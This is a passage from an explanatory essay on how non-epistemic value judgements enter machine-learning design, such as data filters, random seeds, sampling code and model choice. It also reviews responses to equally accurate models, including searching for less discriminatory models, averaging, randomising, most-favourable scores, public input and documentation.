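examples are enough to bring the chosen model's error rate within ε of the best candidate's, with a probability of at least 1 − δ. For 1,000 candidates, a margin of five points and a probability of 95%, that is about 8,500 examples. A million candidates would require about 14,000. This is a reason to limit the set of candidates, and it doesn't depend on anyone's politics.

The proof doesn't help choose between tied models, however. If 20 candidate models make equally few errors on the training examples, the rule allows any of them, and the guarantee covers them all equally. The guarantee also limits only the overall error rate, not which people the chosen model misjudges. Even the assumption that examples are independent draws isn't purely epistemic, since Sterkenburg says theorists adopted it partly for mathematical convenience.

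When two models tie on test scores, the developer may still have epistemic reasons to prefer one. Suppose two skin cancer classifiers score the same, but one relies on ink marks that doctors leave on the skin. Anyone who knows how doctors work has good reason to expect that classifier to fail on unmarked skin. Developers can often find such reasons with stress tests, and should look for them before concluding that they can choose only on the basis of values.

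The lack of an epistemic reason for a choice doesn't show that a social value determines it. David Hume argued in the 18th century that nothing ultimately justifies the belief that the future will resemble the past. Sterkenburg observes that if Hume was right, social values can't justify that belief either. Johnson suggests that people have to stop justifying their assumptions somewhere, and that deciding where to stop is a practical choice that depends on values. Sterkenburg replies that this assumes developers have to make such a decision. Many probably never make it, because they copy a setting from an earlier project.

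Sterkenburg bases this concession on how people build real systems. LeCun's team had to choose the functions inside the network, the range of its random initial weights, and a measure of error that their training method could handle. They had some epistemic reasons for these choices, but no reason that singled out one option as best, and they chose partly for ease of computation. Sterkenburg concludes that non-epistemic judgements inevitably enter the design of learning algorithms.

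This concession is smaller than it may seem, because convenience isn't obviously a social value. Sterkenburg leaves open whether convenience and social values belong in the same category. But he acknowledges that his focus on the learning algorithm is a serious limitation, and finds it plausible that social and ethical considerations influence the algorithm's design, because choices at different stages of a project affect one another. Brown (2024), by contrast, regards practical considerations such as convenience as no less problematic than other non-epistemic values. He also reports that philosophers who study values in science nearly all agree that the value-free ideal is untenable, although defences of it continue to appear.

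Johnson and Sterkenburg therefore disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Both accept that non-epistemic judgements are unavoidable in practice, but they disagree about whether the epistemic reasons for a design are distinct from non-epistemic ones. Sterkenburg holds that they are, and developers have good reason to agree. If every reason were equally social, no one could say what is wrong with a filter that discards good writing without improving accuracy.

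### Why filters are a different case

Johnson and Sterkenburg both set data selection aside. Johnson takes for granted that data contain social patterns and asks about "inference itself" because she wants to challenge the value-free ideal where it is strongest, and Sterkenburg follows her. Neither was trying to settle whether a text filter is value-laden, but that doesn't make filters neutral. Both sides in the older debate accept that values legitimately influence what scientists study, and Sterkenburg thinks choosing training data arguably involves non-epistemic judgements too. LeCun's digits came from mail that passed through the post office in Buffalo, New York. Someone had to decide they were representative enough, and the network later failed on some handwriting styles that were missing from them.

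Selecting data with a quality filter also involves drawing conclusions from them, because the filter is usually a trained classifier whose prediction about each page is uncertain. Rudner's argument therefore applies to the filter's cutoff as it does to the bank's. OpenAI made this kind of value judgement for DALL·E 2 when it treated missing a harmful image as a worse mistake than removing a harmless one.

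The reference corpus raises another problem because it determines what the classifier treats as quality. "Quality" is what philosophers call a thick concept, which both describes and evaluates. *Why values and science* lists thick concepts among the ways values enter science, and says that claims using them are inescapably value-laden. A developer could avoid the word and make only the factual estimate that a page has an 80% chance of coming from Wikipedia rather than the open web, but would then need a separate reason to keep such pages and discard others.

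Douglas accepts that values can influence how much evidence a scientist demands, which she calls an indirect role. She rejects a direct role, in which values serve as evidence for a claim. By her rule, a developer may lower a filter's cutoff because losing rural students' writing would be harmful, but may not treat that harm as evidence that the writing is clear. *Towards a Direct Role for Values in the Heart of Science* questions the rule for claims that are partly ethical. If "this page is good enough to learn from" is such a claim, a view about what people should be able to use the model for could directly support it.

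### Many small choices

Winsberg and Justin Biddle used climate models to make a different argument, part of which Karaca summarises. They argued that values influence a probability itself as well as what people do with it, contrary to Jeffrey's hope that scientists could report probabilities without making value judgements. A climate model's probabilities depend on many approximations and simplifications as well as on basic physics. When a modeller can solve a problem in two ways, each may make different errors more likely, so choosing one reflects a judgement about which errors matter.

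Winsberg adds that nobody can undo this influence afterwards. Climate models have grown over decades, many teams have contributed to them, and later code depends on earlier code. No one person knows why every part is the way it is, so no one can list the values involved and correct for them.

Karaca quotes two 2014 replies to Winsberg. Wendy Parker argued that Winsberg exaggerates how much social values influence estimates of uncertainty in climate prediction. Margaret Morrison accepted that such estimates involve subjective elements, but denied that this makes them any less epistemic. Sterkenburg borrows Parker's term "epistemically unforced" for a choice that the evidence leaves open. The term is useful because an unforced choice needn't reflect a social value. A modeller might choose an approximation because it runs faster, or because a colleague had already written the code.

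Johnson sets aside the fact that several teams often build one system, but this is normal for large language models. The developers of Kimi K2 started from the design of DeepSeek-V3 and so took over many decisions that other people had made for their own reasons. Even the unusually complete record of Olmo 3 covers what the team did more than why. Winsberg's argument about lost reasons probably applies at least as well to large language models as to climate science.

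Researchers can measure the effects of a training choice without knowing the motive for it. Simson and colleagues did this when they measured how different ways of splitting census data affected fairness. A full multiverse analysis, which tests every combination of plausible choices, isn't practical for a large language model, but developers can test the choices that seem most likely to matter.

A choice nobody can reconstruct is different from a model nobody can interpret. A team could document every filter it used and still not understand the model it trained. It could also fully understand a simple scoring sheet without knowing why someone chose its cutoff. In *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, Ratti (2026) argues that scientists can keep meaningful control over important parts of a machine learning system even when its internal workings are obscure.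 By control, he partly means that at least one scientist can explain, by the standards of the field, how a result came about.

### A seed, a corpus and a line of code

The next table applies Ward's four relations to a random seed, to the reference corpus of a quality filter, and to the line of code behind peeking, LLaDA's default sampling rule.

| | Do values cause it? | Does it affect what people value? | Do values motivate it? | Does defending it require values? |
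|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random seed | Indirectly | Yes, but differently with each seed | No | No, because nobody defends it |
| Reference corpus | Yes | Yes | Depends on the developer | Yes |
| Line of sampling code | Indirectly | Yes | Unknown | Yes, when fluency is equal |

Ward doesn't discuss machine learning, but she examines coin flips, which are similar to random seeds. Some philosophers answer arguments like Johnson's by saying that a scientist who has run out of epistemic reasons could flip a coin. De Melo-Martín and Intemann use this possibility to reject the claim that values are logically necessary for accepting a hypothesis. P. D. Magnus replies that values still enter through the decision to flip the coin. If he flips a coin to choose between two restaurants, his preferences don't determine which one he visits, but they explain why he flipped it, since he wanted lunch and didn't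 want to spend long deciding.

Ward thinks both sides are partly right. If a scientist chooses by flipping a coin, the result still affects people, but values no longer motivate the choice of one option over another. Values still cause the choice only if they caused the decision to use a coin. The scientist also no longer needs values to justify the choice, but only because flipping a coin means giving up on justifying it.

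The choice of random seed is arbitrary in that nobody prefers one number to another on moral grounds, even though the number can determine whether a certain applicant gets a loan. But developers have reasons for using only one seed, such as saving money, and this practice has a systematic effect. Ganesh and colleagues found that chance consistently affected predictions for high-earning women more than for any other group, so a developer who trains one model and accepts the result always exposes some people to more chance than others.

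The reference corpus is the clearest case of a value-laden choice. Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt GPT-3's filter and measured the corpus's effect on data, though there is less evidence about its effect on trained models. OpenAI's motives are harder to establish, and it may only have wanted clean text that was easy to get. But anyone who defends Wikipedia as a standard of good writing has to say what the writing should be good for, and for whom. Benchmark scores can be part of the answer, but then the developer needs a reason to care about what those benchmarks cover.

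The philosophers' arguments apply least well to the line of sampling code. Johnson and Sterkenburg discuss how a program draws conclusions from data, and LLaDA has already done that by the time the sampler runs. Inductive risk doesn't fit easily either, because a story about a male manager isn't a mistake, and any harm would come from the pattern across thousands of stories. Ward's relation of effect still applies, because the line makes LLaDA's stories exaggerate the model's existing gender bias.

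Whether a developer can defend the line of code without appealing to its effect on gender depends on how many tokens LLaDA writes at a time. When it wrote two, the line made its stories clearly more fluent, which is a good practical reason to keep it. When it wrote one, the stories were almost equally fluent with or without the line, so a developer would have to defend either version on other grounds, such as the effect on gender or merely the trouble of changing code that works.

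### When the effect becomes known

LLaDA's sampler exaggerated gender differences before anyone had measured the effect, so in that sense the choice of sampler was value-laden from the start.

Learning what the line does can change a team's motives, but it doesn't have to. Suppose three teams find out. One removes the line to get more varied characters, another keeps it to avoid breaking other software, and the third keeps it because it likes the result. The second team foresees the same effect as the others but isn't aiming at it. Its choice isn't free of values in every sense, since convenience is still a non-epistemic reason, but the team hasn't adopted a view about how many managers should be women.

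The clearest change is in how the choice can be justified. Ward ties justifying reasons to the world rather than to a person's psychology, so an effect on women could count against the line even while nobody knew of it. The developers who wrote the line could hardly have weighed that reason, but anyone who keeps it now can. Keeping a default after learning its effect is a new choice between known options. Similarly, if a developer trains 50 models with different random seeds, compares their error rates for men and women, and then picks one, that model's seed is no longer arbitrary, even though a random process generated all 50 seeds.

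Developers can usually estimate a choice's effect, but only with a wide margin of error. In the bank example with noisy results, filling in missing incomes might have reduced or increased the migrants' disadvantage. Keeping the method while waiting for better evidence risks harming migrants, while changing it risks giving up its benefits for nothing. More training runs would narrow the margin of error, but they wouldn't settle which mistake is worse, which is Rudner's question again.

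## What should developers do when performance does not decide?

When two models perform equally well, the developer still has to choose which one to deploy, and that choice can determine who gets a loan or a job interview. The developer's obligations to the people who lose out depend partly on whether an arbitrary choice wrongs them.

### When an arbitrary rule wrongs someone

Creel and Hellman (2022) argue in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* that an employer who interviews only people wearing purple shoelaces doesn't wrong the excluded applicants just by using an arbitrary rule. They call a decision arbitrary if the evidence suggests that another method would serve the decision-maker's own aims better. A bank with a poor model, for example, makes less money than it could. A rejected applicant would have a valid complaint about that only if the bank owed its applicants a duty to pursue profit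 efficiently, and it is hard to see where such a duty would come from.

An employer can still wrong applicants by rejecting them because of their race, which is discrimination, or by announcing one set of criteria and using another, which breaks a promise. Either would be just as wrong if the rule were profitable. Creel and Hellman also make an exception for criminal justice, because the stakes are high enough to give people a claim to accurate decisions. A prisoner whose parole depends on a random seed therefore has a stronger complaint than a loan applicant in the same position.

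An arbitrary rule is a more serious problem when many institutions use it. Suppose the few graduates of one college in a training set all happened to default on their loans. A model may learn to reject that college's graduates, and if every bank uses the model, a reliable borrower who went there can't get a loan from any of them. Creel and Hellman argue that shutting someone out of a large part of lending or employment requires a justification, and an arbitrary rule has none. An accurate rule at least serves the bank's interests, but they doubt that this is always enough to justify the exclusion.

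### How shared defaults concentrate errors

Suppose 1,000 creditworthy people each apply to three banks, and each bank wrongly rejects 100 of them. The number of people rejected by all three depends on how similar the banks' models are.

| | Rejected by each bank | Rejected by at least one | Rejected by all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 100 | 271 | 1 |
| Half of each bank's errors come from a shared default | 100 | 192 | 50 |
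| Same model | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The banks make 300 mistakes in every row, but sharing concentrates them on fewer people. If a shared default makes every bank reject a fraction c of applicants, and each bank independently rejects a fraction d of the rest, the fraction that all k banks reject is

c + (1 − c)dᵏ.

In the middle row, c is 5% and d is about 5.3%. With ten banks instead of three, independent errors would leave almost nobody without a loan, but the shared default would still exclude 50 people. No bank could detect this by testing its own model, because its error rate is the same in all three rows.

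*Picking on the Same Person* (2022) reports that sharing training data between systems reliably made it more likely that the same people would get bad outcomes from all of them. The effect was generally larger for individuals than for demographic groups, so an audit that compares only groups would miss part of it. Results for shared pretrained models were mixed and depended on how developers had adapted the models to their task. Creel and Hellman give the example of image classifiers that different teams built from the same photographs. These classifiers rely on similar background textures, and they confidently label a dragonfly on a patterned lawn chair as a manhole cover.

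It is less clear how often companies use the same model. Creel and Hellman cite a report that over a third of Fortune 100 companies use HireVue to screen candidates, and *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) reports that over 60% use one résumé-screening service. Neither figure shows that the companies use the same model, since a vendor can train a separate one for each client.

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, object that sharing an algorithm needn't exclude more people. If 90 firms each hire one of 100 candidates, ten people are left without a job whether or not the firms share a ranking. A candidate who comes second at one firm can be the top available candidate at the next, because the first firm has already hired its top choice. Separate algorithms would lead to more hiring only if each firm hired everyone above a fixed score, which amounts to assuming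 there are more jobs.

The objection is strong for jobs, where the number of places is roughly fixed, but weaker for loans. A bank with money to lend can approve everyone above its cutoff, and in the table, 99 more people get a loan when the banks make separate errors than when they share a model. The objection hardly applies to language models, because someone whose dialect every chatbot misunderstands isn't competing with other users for a limited number of chatbots that understand them.

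Hedden and Raghavan also doubt that sharing an algorithm makes firms more likely to exclude a whole racial group or sex. If every available algorithm ranks some group last, sharing one guarantees that a group is excluded, while a mix of algorithms might not. If no algorithm is that biased, sharing one can't exclude a whole group, but a mix still could, because each firm might narrowly prefer someone outside the group. They add that discrimination is easier to find when hiring depends on one ranking than on many.

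In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed that firms can make worse decisions overall by adopting the same algorithm, even if it is more accurate than the one each firm would otherwise use. When two firms share a ranking of candidates, the second firm repeats the first's mistakes instead of adding the new information that an independent ranking would bring.

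### Choosing the least discriminatory model

If many models are equally accurate, a developer can train several and deploy the one with the smallest gap between groups. In US law, a rule that treats everyone alike on paper can still be unlawful if it has a disparate impact, meaning that it disadvantages a protected group. A firm can defend such a rule by showing a business need for it. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) explains that the plaintiff can then respond with an alternative that serves the firm equally well and has less disparate impact.

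*The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) argues that firms should look for less discriminatory models themselves instead of waiting for a plaintiff to find one. It says that an equally accurate and less discriminatory model almost always exists, so the law should require a reasonable search from anyone who builds or uses predictive models in areas that civil rights law covers. This proposed duty is not settled law.

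The law is unclear on how hard a firm must search for a less discriminatory algorithm. Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, found no consistent answer in court decisions or regulators' guidance, and still called the question open in a May 2026 revision. The US housing department stressed in 2020 that firms need not accept "materially greater costs", but said in 2023 that an alternative isn't ruled out merely because it costs somewhat more. In 2023, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau also called for firms to search for less discriminatory alternatives. A firm can't assume that these agency statements still apply.

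Hays and colleagues offer a rule for when to stop. Let c be the cost of training another model and b the value of reducing the gap by one percentage point. The search can end when

b × (expected reduction from one more model) ≤ c.

If a model costs $200 to train and the firm values a one-point reduction in the gap at $10,000, it can stop training new models once the next one is expected to reduce the gap by 0.02 points or less. The firm doesn't know the expected reduction, so the method calculates an upper limit on it that is very likely to hold. The firm could show this limit to a court.

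Gains shrink quickly because a new model helps only if its gap is smaller than that of every earlier model. If the models are independent draws from the same procedure and none tie, the 61st has a 1 in 61 chance of having the smallest gap so far. On public credit and housing data, Hays and colleagues found that after about 60 models, each additional one reduced the gap by only hundredths of a percentage point. In several cases, fewer than ten models were enough.

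That result means developers don't have to search endlessly, but it covers only the options that the training procedure varies. If all 60 models drop incomplete records, the bank can't learn from them what would happen if it filled the gaps instead. In *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, Samad, Akinwumi and colleagues (2025) suggest searching more widely by comparing different types of model before tuning any one of them. They developed this approach for lenders with limited resources, using 2021 US mortgage records. They report that in earlier mortgage work, a change to the training method reduced racial disparities in approvals by 13% without reducing accuracy.

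Choosing the least discriminatory model moves the value judgement to deciding which gap to minimise and what number to use for b. US cases usually compare groups' approval rates, but the model with the smallest gap in approval rates may not have the smallest gap in error rates. Requiring the firm to write down these choices before it starts the search can make them visible.

### Averaging and abstaining

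A developer can also keep all the models and average their scores or take a majority vote. This makes the result less dependent on any one seed. Suppose 60% of the models a procedure could produce would approve an applicant. A single model then has a 60% chance of approving her, but a majority vote of 51 independently trained models has about a 93% chance. If the possible models split evenly, however, her chance is 50% with either method.

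As with the combined reward models, averaging can't remove mistakes that all the models share. The developer also has to train and run many models, and Singh and Castillo object that a combined prediction is harder to explain than a single scoring sheet.

Averaging can also hurt the people Creel and Hellman worry about. Hedden and Raghavan point out that firms could combine their separate algorithms into one that would decide at least as well and often better, though this may not be practical. But if every firm used the combined algorithm, anyone it misjudged would be misjudged everywhere. Averaging makes each institution's decisions more stable, but it doesn't give a rejected applicant a second chance elsewhere.

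Another option is to abstain when the models disagree and send the case to a person. How much work this creates depends on how often they disagree. The recidivism models disagreed about roughly 30% of prisoners, so staff would have had to decide about 560 of the 1,881 cases from 2019. The blood-cell models disagreed about 1.2% of images. Reviewers would also never see a case on which every model makes the same mistake.

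Averaging and abstention both still require value judgements. Someone has to decide which models to include in the average, or how much disagreement should trigger abstention. Abstention also leaves the final decision to reviewers, who have their own habits and biases.

### Choosing at random

Creel and Hellman want to stop the same people from being excluded repeatedly, even if individual decisions remain arbitrary. They imagine 1,000 applicants, ten of whom are qualified. One model identifies every qualified applicant except Juan, and another identifies every one except Alice. Both are 99.9% accurate (the article says 99.99%, but one error in 1,000 is 0.1%). If every company uses the first model, Juan never gets an interview.

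Their solution, taken from a 2017 proposal by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, is to keep a set of good models and draw one at random for each decision. If five companies each draw from these two models, Alice and Juan each have a 31 in 32 chance of reaching at least one shortlist. This requires each company to make its own draw. If a vendor draws once for each applicant and sends the result to all five, Juan's chance falls to one in two.

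When the models are equally accurate, the companies lose little or nothing on average by randomising. But this argument rests on an invented example, and no trial shows what randomisation does in a real job market. Singh and Castillo cite a 2025 study by Meyer and colleagues as evidence that people often view randomisation unfavourably. If the number of jobs is fixed, it also changes which applicants are left out without reducing their number.

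Hedden and Raghavan question whether fairness calls for a lottery, since some candidates have a better claim to a job than others. They argue that even if fairness requires chances in proportion to merit, a lottery may be further from that ideal than a fixed ranking. Suppose one candidate should have a 90% chance and another 10%. Giving the job to the stronger candidate is closer to those chances than tossing a coin.

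This objection has little force for Alice and Juan, who are equally qualified. In practice, though, a company can't tell whether two people are equally qualified or whether one model is wrong about them. Randomisation avoids choosing between tied models, but the company still has to judge that spreading the errors is better than concentrating them, and decide which models are good enough to include.

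### Giving people the most favourable score

For prisoners in Catalonia, Singh and Castillo propose settling disagreements between models in the prisoner's favour. Each person gets the lowest risk score any of the 78 models assigns, so one favourable score is enough to keep a prisoner from being flagged as likely to reoffend. They base this on the legal principle that doubt should favour the defendant, and describe the policy as a built-in appeal. A prisoner rarely knows how the score works, so can't point out that an equally good model would have been more lenient.

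The next table shows results for people released in 2019. The middle column is an average over ten scoring sheets, each used alone.

| | Current tool | One new scoring sheet | Lowest of 78 scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 71.5% | 64.6% | 71.2% |
| Share of non-reoffenders flagged | 5.2% | 43.0% | 27.8% |
| Share of reoffenders missed | 84.3% | 17.0% | 31.1% |

About 29% of the 1,881 people reoffended, so the current tool can be fairly accurate even though it rarely flags anyone and misses most reoffenders. Compared with a single new sheet, the lowest-score policy wrongly flags about 200 fewer people and misses about 77 more reoffenders. It therefore does less harm overall only if missing a reoffender is less than about 2.6 times as bad as wrongly flagging someone.

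The policy was more accurate than combining the models or picking one at random, when accuracy is averaged over reoffenders and non-reoffenders with equal weight. Part of its success may be specific to these data. Most people don't reoffend, but the training records for 2015 to 2018 contained only people who had reoffended, so the models probably overestimated risk. A higher cutoff on one model might have corrected much of that error. The ten single sheets also predate the search for smaller gaps between groups, so the policy isn't the only difference between the last two columns.

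Adding a model to the set can lower a prisoner's score but never raise it, so whoever decides which models qualify also decides how lenient the policy is. Prisoners may get their scores from different models, but staff can still trace each score to one readable sheet.

Singh and Castillo recommend the approach for punitive decisions, where an overestimate harms the person being judged. It is harder to apply to loans, because approval also harms a borrower who can't repay, and it can't work for a fixed number of jobs, because not everyone can move up the list. Of all the responses, this one makes the value judgement most visible, because the institution states whom it favours when the evidence is unclear.

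### Asking the public

Developers have no special authority over such questions. In *Preventing Harmful Data Practices by using Participatory Input*, Simson, Draxler and colleagues (2025) therefore asked members of the public how to build a model that predicts who has public health insurance in the US, the same task as in the multiverse analysis of fairness. The team rewrote the technical options in plain language over several rounds, then presented them to volunteers from around the world on a citizen science website.

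Four design decisions, such as whether to use race and sex as inputs and whether to prefer a simple or a complex model, produced 16,352 possible models. Four more decisions about how to evaluate them raised the total to 784,896 combinations. The team discarded options that a wide majority of respondents found unacceptable, which left fewer models to train.

Most of the 16,352 models come from a single decision about which racial groups to leave out of the training data. That decision appears to have 511 options, one for each way of keeping at least one of nine groups. If the public decided that no group should be left out, only 32 models would remain.

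Simson and colleagues report that the volunteers' choices could be better than common practice among developers, who often drop small groups. But volunteers on a science website may have little in common with the people who risk losing health cover, and a majority can overlook a small group's interests. The researchers warn that a company may collect opinions and then ignore them, and that people without technical training can miss problems such as overfitting.

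Such involvement is still rare. Simson and colleagues cite a review of 80 participatory AI projects in which only 10% gave people a say in design tasks such as choosing models or inputs. Asking the public involves more people in the value judgement and makes it visible, but developers still make part of that judgement when they decide which questions to ask, how to word them and what counts as a wide majority.

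### Recording choices and reasons

The easiest response is to write down each choice and the reason for it. This works best when the developers knew they were making a judgement. Suppose a company wants a model to find good employees and defines "good" by sales figures, because teamwork is hard to measure. A short note about that decision lets managers and applicants see what the model is designed to favour, and dispute it.

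A record of reasons is less useful when nobody foresaw the effect. In 2019 Obermeyer and colleagues examined a US system that selected patients for extra care, using past spending on their health as a measure of need. Less money was spent on Black patients than on others who were equally ill, so the system underestimated their needs. Its developers might honestly have noted that spending data were plentiful, but that note wouldn't have revealed the problem. The developers of LLaDA's sampler could likewise have explained their line of code in full without mentioning gender.

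Developers therefore need to record the effects of their choices as well as their reasons, and they can discover those effects only by testing. Training can produce a model that meets its written goal in a way nobody expected, like the skin cancer classifier that relied on doctors' ink marks, and no account of the developers' values would reveal this.

The record also has to make sense to its readers. A bank and its customers may mean different things by "fair", so a customer learns very little from "we chose the fairer model". "This model rejects 5% of creditworthy citizens and 9% of creditworthy migrants" is more useful, especially if the record gives the corresponding figures for the model the bank turned down. Recording a choice makes the value judgement visible but doesn't remove it, and the record protects applicants only if someone has the power to act on it.

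### Which choices to examine first

No developer can do all this for every default. But defaults differ greatly in how much harm they can cause and how much work they take to check, so a developer can start with the ones where a check is likely to be most worthwhile.

How the model will be used matters before any technical detail. A setting deserves more attention if errors are serious, and if the people affected have no alternative. The same cutoff is a bigger concern at the only bank in a rural county than at one of twenty banks in a city. After that, the experiments suggest the following order.

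| Choice | Why check it early | Cheapest useful check |
|---|---|---|
| Cutoff or sampling rule | It changes results directly | Rerun the finished model with another setting |
| Text filter or rule for dropping records | Later steps can't fully restore what it removes | Count what each group loses |
| Base model, reward model or teacher | Many developers may inherit the same preferences | Put the same questions to several candidates |
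| Method for missing entries | It can change fairness without changing accuracy | Retrain with several seeds |

Cutoffs and sampling rules come first mainly because they are easy to test. A developer can try another cutoff in minutes, and in the multiverse analysis the cutoff was among the decisions that affected fairness most. Filters come next because reweighting can't restore what they removed, although testing them properly takes more work.

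A developer can train a handful of models with different random seeds to see how much the results vary, then decide whether to average the models' predictions, pick one model at random or accept the variation. The developer can usually put off examining the small changes from TF32 arithmetic, unless an audit result is very close to its limit.

Developers can also divide the work of examining shared components. Because of the homogenization that Ganesh and colleagues describe, a widely copied default is a greater risk than an unusual one, but examining it takes less work per user. If the publisher of a popular dataset measures how much text in each dialect its filter removes, every team that uses the dataset can rely on the same figures. Teams that fine-tune models trained on it then need to check only what their own changes add.

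Some defaults will remain untested when the budget runs out. The developer can still list them so that the next team doesn't assume they passed testing.
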